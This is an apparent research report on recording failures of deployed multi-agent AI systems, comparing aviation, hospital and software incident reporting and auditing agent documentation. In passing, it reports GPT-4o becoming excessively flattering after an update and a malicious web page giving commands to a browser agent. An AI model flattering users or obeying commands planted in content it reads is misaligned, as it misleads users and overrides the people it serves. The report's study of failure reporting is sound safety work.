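# Recording the failures of deployed AI agent teams: documentation practice and the feasibility of failure databases

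## What a failure record is and what it is for

A failure record is a structured account of one occasion when an AI agent, or a team of agents, did not do what the organisation using it intended. It includes the cause, as far as it is known, and the action that followed. A failure database is a maintained, searchable collection of these records, kept by one organisation or shared among many. Civil aviation has run similar reporting systems since the 1970s, but the practice is still new for AI agents.

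An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or another service's programming interface. Companies already use agents built on large language models (LLMs) to process documents, answer customers and write code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness runs the loop and translates the model's text into actions, and the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, files and memory. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it into use.

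An agent team consists of two or more agents that share a task, messages, memory or tools, with or without a human in the group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with agents that arrange computer access and payroll.

Suppose an online shop maintains its software with a team of three agents: a planner turns an employee's request into instructions, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer checks and approves it. An employee asks the team to delete the accounts flagged as tests from the customer database. In its message to the coder, the planner instead describes these as accounts that have never placed an order. The coder writes a script that deletes every account without an order. The reviewer receives the planner's message and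 the script, sees that they match, and approves the script. Overnight it deletes the accounts of 400 real customers who had registered but not yet bought anything. No error message appears, and the shop learns of the loss four days later, when people complain that they cannot log in.

### Failures, near misses and incidents

The event at the shop is a failure because the agent team did not do what its deployer intended. It would have been a failure even if the script had crashed on its first line and deleted nothing. If an engineer had read the script in the afternoon and stopped it, the event would have been a near miss, which is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Customers lost their accounts, so the event is also an incident.

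The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines these terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event or chain of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. The definitions expressly cover events that arise when several AI systems interact. They also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so the deletion of the shop's accounts qualifies as an incident if the shop lost business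 as a result.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define "incident" differently, counting near misses as incidents, and they found no agreed definition in the literature as of July 2025. Two databases could therefore give quite different incident counts for the same events. A larger difficulty for anyone who runs agents is that both definitions are based on harm. The script that crashes on its first line is neither an incident nor a hazard, yet an engineering team may see more failures of that sort, by far, than of any other. An incident also need not be a failure, because an agent can cause one by doing exactly what its deployer wants, if the deployer wants something unlawful.

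### From the trace to the shared database

People use "the log" and "the database" loosely for four different things: the trace of a run, the failure record someone makes from it, the organisation's own database, and a database shared across organisations. Information about the shop's lost accounts could pass through all four, losing detail at each step.

The trace is the step-by-step log of one run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, outputs and messages between agents. The shop's trace would contain the employee's request, the planner's wrong description, the script and the approval. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, call such logs semi-structured. The logging software supplies an orderly structure (which step called which, which model ran, how long it took) that contains a lot of free text. A logger may cover the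 run as a whole, single calls to a model or tool, or communication between agents. If a shop logs only single calls, the planner's output and the coder's input will be separate entries with no link between them. A logger may also omit reasoning text or the permissions under which an agent acted. Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. In the shop's case, even a perfect trace would not explain why somebody set up the reviewer without access to the employee's request.

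To make a failure record, an engineer reads the trace and writes perhaps a page on what happened, why, and what the shop changed. The record is meant to leave out most of the trace's text, but it also loses some of the doubt about the cause. The planner may have caused the loss by misdescribing the accounts, or the shop may have caused it by hiding the request from the reviewer or by letting a script delete customer data without a person's consent. Engineers call deciding which agent and which step caused a failure "failure attribution". If the form has a single field for "cause", the engineer has to choose one, and a later reader can re-examine that choice only if the trace still exists.

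In the shop's own database, the page becomes an entry with a date, a severity, a category and a link to the trace. The entry can be compared with others, but the category is coarse. "Communication between agents" covers both a wrong description and a message that never arrived, which need different repairs. If the shop deletes its traces after thirty days, to save storage or to protect customers, the link will stop working.

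Before sending anything to a shared database, the shop will remove customer details, its code and probably its prompts. The OECD's reporting form suggests what might be left. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional criteria include the system's name and version, the steps to reproduce the event, and a checkbox with a short text field for interaction between several AI systems. A shop that completes only the mandatory fields could accurately report that an AI coding tool had deleted 400 customer accounts. Another company with the same arrangement of agents would not learn from this report that its reviewer ought to see the original request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal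 and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, find the same weakness in existing public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which depend on voluntary reports and public material and usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before acting.

### The uses of a record

Wei and Heim list several purposes for incident information, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. For agent teams, the five most obvious uses require different information.

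| Use | What the record has to contain | Where it can be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing one failure | The full trace, including messages between agents, tool results and the versions of model and prompts | With the deployer; the developer may hold part of it |
| Spotting repeats | Many short entries with consistent categories | The organisation's own database |
| Designing tests | The original request, the files and settings at the time, and a statement of the correct result | The organisation's own database, with traces attached |
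| Warning others | The mechanism and the affected products, without private material | A shared database |
| Holding someone to account | Who configured, permitted and approved what, and when, with protection against later changes | Wherever an investigator or court can reach it |

A single record will rarely serve all five. Learning and accountability conflict most sharply. According to Wei and Heim, reporting systems that serve both are rare because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer a report to the agency that imposes it. The same conflict can arise inside a company. The most useful sentence the shop's engineer could write, "I gave the script access to the live database and did not read it," is also the one most likely to get the engineer into trouble.

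Learning from failures also requires records of events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The ratio for agent teams is unknown, but if it is similar, a database that admits only harmful events would exclude most of the incidents people could learn from.

Failure records can help engineers spot repeats only if failures recur. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within a fixed agent team are often limited in kind and recurring, so an engineer facing a new failure can look for a similar past one. A team that changes every month may not repeat its old failures. The paper also notes that labelled failure data with explicit root causes are extremely scarce.

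### Why a rate needs a denominator

Even a good collection of failures does not give a failure rate. Calculating the rate also requires the number of runs or deployments in which a failure could have occurred. Suppose the shop records 12 failures in 400 runs and a larger competitor records 30 in 10,000. A shared database would show 12 failures for the shop and 30 for the competitor, making the competitor look worse even though its failure rate is 0.3% and the shop's is 3%.

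The number of records is also an uncertain measure of how often agents fail. If a team makes *N* runs, each fails with probability *p*, and people notice and record a share *d* of the failures, the expected number of records is *N* × *p* × *d*. Records can increase because the team is used more, the agents get worse, or people notice and record a larger share of failures. Knowing *N* accounts for heavier use but doesn't separate the other two causes.

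There is some evidence that *d* can be well below one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes failures in a production agent system that set off none of its detectors and were discovered hours to months later. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that monitors such a system and had ten silent failures of its own during the study. The first draft listed eight, and a comparison with the code's change history revealed the other two. This is one small case, but the researchers were deliberately keeping a failure log and still missed a fifth of the entries at first, so a busy company will probably do worse.

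*Name it to tame it*, an OECD explainer, says common reporting can help policymakers understand the types and frequencies of incidents. Reports on the OECD's form could show the types, but the form has no field for the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The nearest field is "breadth of deployment", with options that range from a pilot project to widespread use. Calculating a rate would also require choosing what counts as a run. One request to the shop's team could be counted as one run by the team, three runs by single agents or perhaps forty tool calls, and each choice gives a different rate.

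Failure records need a denominator, the total number of runs, when someone uses them to compare two products, price insurance or claim that a repair worked. Diagnosing a failure or warning others about it doesn't require one. The number of runs also matters when a database contains no failures. An organization with no failures in 50 runs cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate of nearly 6%, even if it would have noticed every failure.

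### Why agent teams are hard to document

Ordinary software also fails in puzzling ways, and engineers have methods for tracing a fault across many machines. They can often rely on the program staying the same between the failure and the investigation, and on an error message to show roughly where things went wrong. They can rely on both less when they investigate failures in agent teams.

An agent team's runs do not repeat exactly. An LLM usually chooses its words with some randomness, and files, websites and the other agents' messages may differ the next time. The shop could give its team the same request twenty times and get the wrong description in three of the runs. The "steps to reproduce", a standard part of a software bug report, would then give only a rough estimate of how often the failure occurs, since three in twenty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.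 On repair, Wei and Heim contrast security flaws, which developers can patch, with AI safety incidents, which are probabilistic and harder to remove from a model.

Models and prompts can also change without any action by the deployer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused this in combination. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation. Ezell and colleagues use both cases to show how development decisions lead to whole classes of failure. Both cases involved chatbots, but a deployer that builds an agent team on another company's model faces the same risk unless that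 company lets it keep a fixed version. If a failure record omits the model version and prompts in use at the time, readers may be unable to tell whether it still describes the current team.

The cause of a failure can also come well before the damage. The shop lost its accounts at night because of a message the planner had sent that afternoon, and two other agents had handled the task in between. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) notes that failures of such systems can be semantic, meaning that the software runs as designed but the content is wrong, so no error appears. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that failures often spread across long traces and are difficult to locate by manual inspection alone. Agreement between agents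 is weak evidence that the work is correct, because a reviewer's approval in the trace may repeat the original error. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe errors that propagate from agent to agent, agents that reinforce each other's mistakes, and teams built on similar models that share the same weaknesses.

Finally, different companies may own different components of the system. The shop might rent its model from one firm and its harness from another, and hire a consultancy to write the prompts, so that no single party holds all the evidence. Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments with agreed rules and from open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can at least require every agent's log to be collected. If the shop's purchasing agent negotiates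 with a supplier's sales agent and the wrong parts arrive, both firms have the messages, but each has only its own agent's reasoning and no obvious reason to share it.

These difficulties depend on who keeps the database. A deployer with its own database has the traces and the context, but it may have too few failures to see a pattern and know little about what changed inside the model. A developer can see the same fault at many customers without knowing what any of them intended. A shared database might gather enough cases to reveal rare failures, if firms were willing to submit more than seven fields. Is a failure database for agent teams feasible, and if so, for which of these keepers and at what level of detail?

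## What aviation, medicine and software show about reporting failures

Aviation, medicine and software engineering have recorded failures for long enough to give some idea of what a database of agent failures could achieve. People in other fields usually cite aviation's reporting system. Hospitals copied it with disappointing results, and researchers have measured how much the hospital reports miss by comparing them with patients' notes.

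### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following spring. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it could suspend their licences. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA decided that the programme would work better if NASA, which was independent and had no enforcement role, received and analysed the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

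NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles reports. Pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can report incidents, such as climbing above an assigned altitude after mishearing a controller. They fill in a form, online or on paper, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If they see a hazard that somebody ought to fix, they send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can act on it. They merge reports of the same event into one record and select some reports for full analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a point before coding the report with the system's taxonomy. NASA returns the strip to the reporter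 as proof of filing, removes any other identifying details, and destroys the original. The coded version goes into a public database, although under 20% of reports get that far, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The returned strip can help protect the first officer from a penalty. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, again except for accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the accident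 investigators and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Because the protection excludes accidents and crimes, ASRS mostly contains near misses and lesser failures. After some 1.4 million reports, NASA said that it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA began correcting a chart that showed a holding pattern in a different direction from the controllers' chart. The system works well for faults like these because many crews use the same taxiway or chart, a few reports are enough to reveal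 the fault, and one office can fix it. NASA cannot order repairs, however, and it states in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports. The alert count also does not measure how many accidents the alerts prevented.

The reports also cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of an event or a stable trend, as NASA itself says (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). According to the FAA, this is because some people have never heard of the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and some reporters mainly want the protection from penalty. The FAA advises using the reports to identify hazards rather than distributions or trends. For example, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so the drop does not show that flying suddenly became much safer.

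### What hospital reports miss

A hospital keeps notes on every patient, whether or not anything goes wrong, so researchers can read a sample of the notes, list the harm they find, and check how much of it was in the hospital's reporting system.

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) did this for one large English hospital. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) covered 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses had screened the records for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors had reviewed the records with at least one. The researchers then checked whether the adverse events found this way also appeared in staff incident reports, patients' formal and informal complaints, and legal claims.

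Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) studied three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals*. They used the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which trained reviewers scan a patient's chart for "triggers", such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient came to harm, and a physician signs off the result.

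The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) started instead from known cases of harm to Medicare patients and asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured them. It published two such studies, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The detailed figures below for the later study come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

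| Study | Patients | Harm found | Already in the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions, 2004 | 110 admissions with harm | 6 (5%) |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 5,375 records, 2004 | 498 adverse events | 10 (2.0%) from staff; 18 (3.6%) including complaints and claims |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 records, 2004 | 393 adverse events, 354 of them by the trigger tool | 4 (1.0%) |
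| HHS OIG, earlier study | National sample of Medicare patients, 2008 | Harm events from an earlier review | About 14% |
| HHS OIG, later study | Medicare patients, 2018 | 266 harm events | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |

These percentages measure different things. The Dutch researchers deliberately included many patients who had died. The later HHS OIG study counted an event as captured if any surveillance system had picked it up. More than half of the captured events came from reviews of medical records, so the rise from 14% to 35% need not mean that staff were reporting more. Reviewers also have to judge what counts as harm. Still, incident reporting captured between 1% and about 14% of the harm in the four studies that measured it separately. The shop's engineers have less training in reporting and no professional duty to do it, so they could hardly expect to do better by relying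 on people to speak up.

Record review also misses incidents. Sari and colleagues counted 324 safety incidents, including harmless ones, and 21 of them appeared only in the reporting system. Staff sometimes know about events that nobody wrote in the notes.

Staff often fail to report harm because they do not regard it as harm or do not think it is reportable. In the earlier HHS OIG study, hospital administrators said that staff had not thought 61% of all the harm events were reportable, and that staff would normally have reported another 25% but did not this time. Administrators may be reluctant to mention fear as a reason. In the later study, staff had failed to record 46% of the missed events because they did not regard them as harm, and hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Legal requirements did not ensure reporting either. According to HHS OIG's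 *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, but the hospitals reported only five.

In the Dutch study, staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 matched an adverse event that the doctors had found. Staff mostly reported other things, and the paper notes that health professionals often report departures from procedure.

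### Macrae's critique and the replies

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, thinks it is a mistake to ask for more reports, even if hospitals miss most of the harm. Macrae, a psychologist who has also advised the National Health Service (NHS), argues that hospitals copied the visible part of aviation's system, the collection of reports, but left out the investigations that made the reports useful.

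Macrae uses two images from the early patient safety movement. In the "orange wire", somebody discovers a defective wire in one aircraft, and the whole industry promptly checks every aircraft of that type. The second image is the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets in which British Airways kept its past investigations in 1989, most of them of only historic value. Macrae says hospitals wanted a system that would prompt action, as the orange wire did, but built one that stored reports, as the filing cabinets did. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the NHS's national system, and another report of an ordinary fall adds little new information. Airline safety investigators, by contrast, worry about over-reporting, because too many routine reports can hide the important ones.

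Several practical recommendations follow from his view that a report is only a trigger for an investigation:

- The report can be short. If a patient received somebody else's medicine, that fact is enough to start an inquiry, and early details are often wrong anyway.
- Categories should be simple enough to search by, since the investigation will establish the causes.
- An independent safety team should run the system and report to the board. Staff who must report to their own manager may hold back, and the manager may use the report to punish them.
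- Managers should have to account for what they improved afterwards, rather than for how many incidents they had.

Macrae also rejects report counts as a measure of safety, since a decline may only mean that staff have grown used to a problem. He accepts that publicity about a hazard will produce more reports of it, but regards this as an advantage because the extra reports can teach a great deal even though they distort the statistics.

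Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015), whose group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care, replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that hospitals should not try to fix underreporting simply by aiming for more reports, but saw an opportunity to target particular disciplines or professional groups. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae granted that the group's advanced methods of analysing reports can yield insights into the causes of common events and help to set priorities. He still thought that collecting and analysing large quantities of data was distracting hospitals from the collaborative work of putting things right. Similarly, *Incident reporting and patient safety*, a commentary on the English chart-review study, argues that the monthly totals hospital risk managers produce show little except how willing staff are to report.

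Macrae argues from experience and does not test whether hospitals that investigate more become safer, but the later HHS OIG study supports his description of the problem. Of the 94 harm events that hospitals captured, the inspectors had enough information about 48. The hospitals had investigated 17 of these and changed something after 11. Macrae's complaint about too many reports is also compatible with the evidence of underreporting, because, as the 353 Dutch reports suggest, a system can receive many reports and still miss most of the events that matter.

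Investigating single cases and analysing reports in bulk suit different kinds of failure. One report of a defective wire justifies an inspection, but a weakness that causes slight trouble in thousands of places may become clear only when somebody reads the reports together. Agent teams probably have failures of both kinds, so an organisation that follows Macrae and investigates a few cases properly would still have some use for a large collection of less detailed reports.

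### Post-mortems and security catalogues

Software companies investigate a failure by writing a post-mortem, which covers what happened, why, and what will change. Web companies such as Etsy and Google popularised a "blameless" version in the 2010s. Someone assembles a timeline from the logs and from staff messages sent during the event. The people involved then explain what they could see at each point and why their actions seemed sensible. The group identifies the conditions that allowed the failure, assigns each repair to a named person, and shares the document with other teams.

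"Blameless" means that the reviewers assume people acted reasonably on the information they had. At the online shop, an ordinary inquiry might end once the reviewers found that an engineer had carelessly given a script access to the live database. In a blameless inquiry, they would go on to ask why the shop's tools grant that access by default and why nobody else has to approve it. The engineer can answer honestly because the company has promised not to punish people for honest answers.

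That promise serves a similar purpose to the FAA's waiver, but it is weaker because no outside body guarantees it, and the manager who reads the post-mortem may also decide on the engineer's next promotion. Macrae's objection to reporting to one's boss applies here too. Companies also tend to reserve post-mortems for failures above a certain severity, because the meetings take time, so the collection leaves out harmless failures. And a post-mortem does little good if nobody carries out the repairs.

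Nobody feels guilty about blaming an agent, so a review can easily stop at "the planner misdescribed the accounts". This is the same mistake as stopping at "the engineer was careless", and it leaves the organization with little to do except reword a prompt.

Public catalogues in computer security show that a collection of incidents can mislead people who treat it as a representative sample. Kumar and colleagues, who compiled a catalogue of agent failures, took two warnings from these catalogues. One concerns the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), which lists security breaches that have become public. Its maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its sources. If one industry must disclose its breaches and another need not, the first will be overrepresented, and a reader may conclude that it has worse security when it may only have stricter disclosure laws.

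The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government, lists known weaknesses in software. Audits of it have shown that inconsistent entries can change the conclusions people draw from the data. For example, if some entries give a vendor's full name and others an abbreviation, a simple count will treat the vendor as two companies and make each look safer than the vendor really is. A database of agent failures would be at least as prone to this problem, because one failure can involve a model, a harness and several tools, each with its own maker and version. Kumar and colleagues responded by merging duplicate reports under written rules, linking each record to a source, and declining to estimate failure rates from their catalogue.

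### How far the comparison holds for agents

ASRS had a trusted third party from its first year, but there is no equivalent for agent failures. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared three public AI incident databases with older systems and observed that no government ran them and no law made disclosure mandatory. They suggested anonymous submission, with ASRS as the model. A neutral body could offer anonymity fairly quickly, but it could not offer the penalty waiver that ASRS reporters also receive, because only a regulator that can impose penalties can waive them. Even with a waiver, a company might stay silent for fear of being sued by its customers.

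Reports of agent failures would also be harder to anonymize. Any of thousands of pilots could have made a given altitude error, but an unusual combination of tools may identify an agent team's owner to anyone in the industry. NASA deals with the risk partly by destroying the original reports. If investigators of agent failures did the same, they would lose the trace and could no longer check whether the recorded cause is correct.

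Aviation also has trained reporters. The first officer was in the cockpit, understands altitude clearances, and can answer the analyst's questions by telephone. Nobody at the shop was present when the script deleted the accounts. An engineer can ask the planner afterwards why it described the accounts wrongly, but the model will generate a new answer from whatever text it receives, and that answer may have little to do with what produced the original message. The engineer therefore has to work out what happened by reading the trace.

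AI agent teams also partly lack stable equipment. A confusing taxiway marking confuses pilots until someone repaints it, so a report about it stays useful for years. Turri and Dzombak argued that AI failures had so far depended on the particular system and setting, while failures in the older fields typically came from faulty parts that many systems shared. They therefore wanted AI records to cover longer timelines, including changes to data and any retraining of the model.

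Their point about common parts has probably weakened since 2022. Many companies now build agents on the same few models, often with the same harnesses, and a fault in a popular harness would be quite like an orange wire. The shop's failure falls between a shared fault and a private one, because its prompts are its own but many other companies may also have given a reviewing agent the instructions without the original request. Sharing records should help most with faults in common components and designs, and least with mistakes in one company's private settings.

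A common vocabulary takes a long time to build. ASRS gets consistent entries because its own analysts do the coding. American hospitals have no such arrangement, and in its later report HHS OIG was still recommending that federal agencies agree on definitions of harm and create a taxonomy, which they have not yet done. For AI, Turri and Dzombak distinguish the observable features of a failure from its underlying causes, and warn that taxonomies rely too heavily on the features. They think a rigorous description of those features can still help analysts find the causes, as it does in ASRS. Together with Macrae's advice, this suggests that AI failure databases could start by standardizing how they record the tool, the action and the damage, and leave the cause in prose until enough investigations exist to show which categories are useful.

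Agents have a large advantage over cockpits and hospitals because their software can log every step automatically, which gives the organisation something like a patient's chart for every run. In the three American hospitals, voluntary reporting found four adverse events and the trigger tool found 354. An agent's deployer can use the trigger method too. Triggers might include an agent deleting more than a set number of records, a person undoing an agent's action, or a large difference between the employee's request and the instructions that reach the coder. With the first trigger, an engineer at the shop could have compared the request with the script the next morning, three days before customers began to complain.

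Logs also supply the denominator that ASRS lacks. Suppose the shop's team makes 10,000 runs in a year, and an engineer reads the traces of 200 random runs and finds six failures. The estimated failure rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 6.4%, provided the engineer can recognise a failure from the trace. The shop can then check how many of the six were already in its database, as the chart-review researchers did. If only one was, staff are recording roughly a sixth of the failures, although six cases give only a rough idea. Triggers cannot produce these estimates, because they select the runs that look suspicious. The shop would need both triggers and random samples, and somebody with the time to read the traces.

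A trace still covers less than a patient's chart. Nurses and doctors write down what they observe of the patient, including harm that nobody expected. The shop's software records messages and tool calls, and the deletion looks like a success in the trace of the night's run. The evidence of the failure was in the customers' complaints, which went to a different system. The shop would have to link those complaints to the run before it could count them, and it would still need people to report effects that no log contains.

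## Surveys and audits: what organisations write down about their agents

An organisation can match customers' complaints to its agents' logs only if it has kept both. To find out what organisations keep, some researchers audit the documents that companies publish about their AI systems, and others survey the people who build and run agents about what they record internally. The audits mostly cover developers and the surveys mostly cover deployers, so a poor result in one does not confirm a poor result in the other.

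### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use without engineering skills. For each agent they tried to fill in 45 fields, including the underlying model, the user's ability to stop the agent, and safety testing by outsiders. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. A second researcher checked every entry. Developers then had four weeks to send corrections, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

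No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Most of the gaps are in eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) are blank, compared with about 8% of entries in the other fields. The filled entries are also short, averaging 14 words.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing how the developer tested the product and what risks it found. Customers of the other agents can at best read about the underlying model, which the developer may have tested without the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code had an entry in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had an entry in one.

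Enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents, had the highest share of blank safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). A company building its own agent team will therefore probably buy from the group with the least safety documentation. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, in which neither can fully see what the other contributed.

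The index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, all of which security researchers or affected parties had already made public. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a malicious web page could give commands to Perplexity's Comet browser. For the other 22 agents, a reader cannot tell whether nothing went wrong, nobody noticed a failure, or nobody published one. Most of the documented cases are weaknesses that an attacker could use. A misunderstanding between a planner and a coder, like the one at the online shop, would be unlikely to interest a security researcher.

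A developer with a blank entry in the index may still have records on file. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, underwent penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results. The company presumably has a report on file that no outside auditor could count.

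The entries on traces are more directly useful to a deployer, who can store only what the product shows. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many enterprise platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

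Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*. Developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. The second edition covers fewer systems in more depth and uses different fields, so comparing them cannot show whether documentation improved during the year. Both editions leave out agents that a company builds only for itself, so the shop's planner, coder and reviewer would not appear in either.

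### What developers publish about the underlying models

An engineer who investigates an agent's failure also needs to know about the underlying model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough information. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

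The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before the latest sharp fall. Part of the fall comes from changes in method, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies have also withdrawn information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a low score may mean that a company is secretive, or only that its staff lacked time to respond.

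Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Anyone deploying an agent team would most need the information on use and effects, because it would probably include problems that other customers had.

Thousands of smaller developers share models on Hugging Face, a public website, and are supposed to describe each one in a model card, a short document on what the model is for, how the developer trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported that 60% of 55,280 models had no card. In a sample of 378 cards, more than half covered the model's details, training data and intended use, but almost none covered ethical considerations or caveats.

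Later counts differ widely. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the cards of 500 models by hand and found that about 74% had no information about evaluation. Of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% included evaluation metrics, but over 80% did not explain how to interpret the model's behaviour. The choice of sample probably explains much of the difference. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that models with many downloads have longer cards. A sample that favours popular models will therefore make the whole site look better documented than it is.

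*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) is the largest of the recent counts and does not rely on a hand-picked sample. It used software to turn public model pages into "bills of materials", which are inventories of a model's components and origins. It scored 97,940 of these for completeness in five categories and found a mean of 54 out of 100. The required fields and basic facts about the component scored well. Model-card documentation scored lowest, with a mean of 19.5% and a median of 16.7%, even though the study chose models that other people visibly reuse.

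A completeness score also does not measure whether the entries are correct. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of theory and practice, mentions public documents that state the wrong licence, which could lead a user to break the real one unknowingly. A wrong statement about a model's limits could do more damage than a blank, since an engineer who sees a blank at least knows to test.

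### What teams report about their own records

Model cards describe a product before anything has gone wrong. To learn what organisations write down afterwards, researchers have to ask them.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful studies. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, of which 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers worked at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

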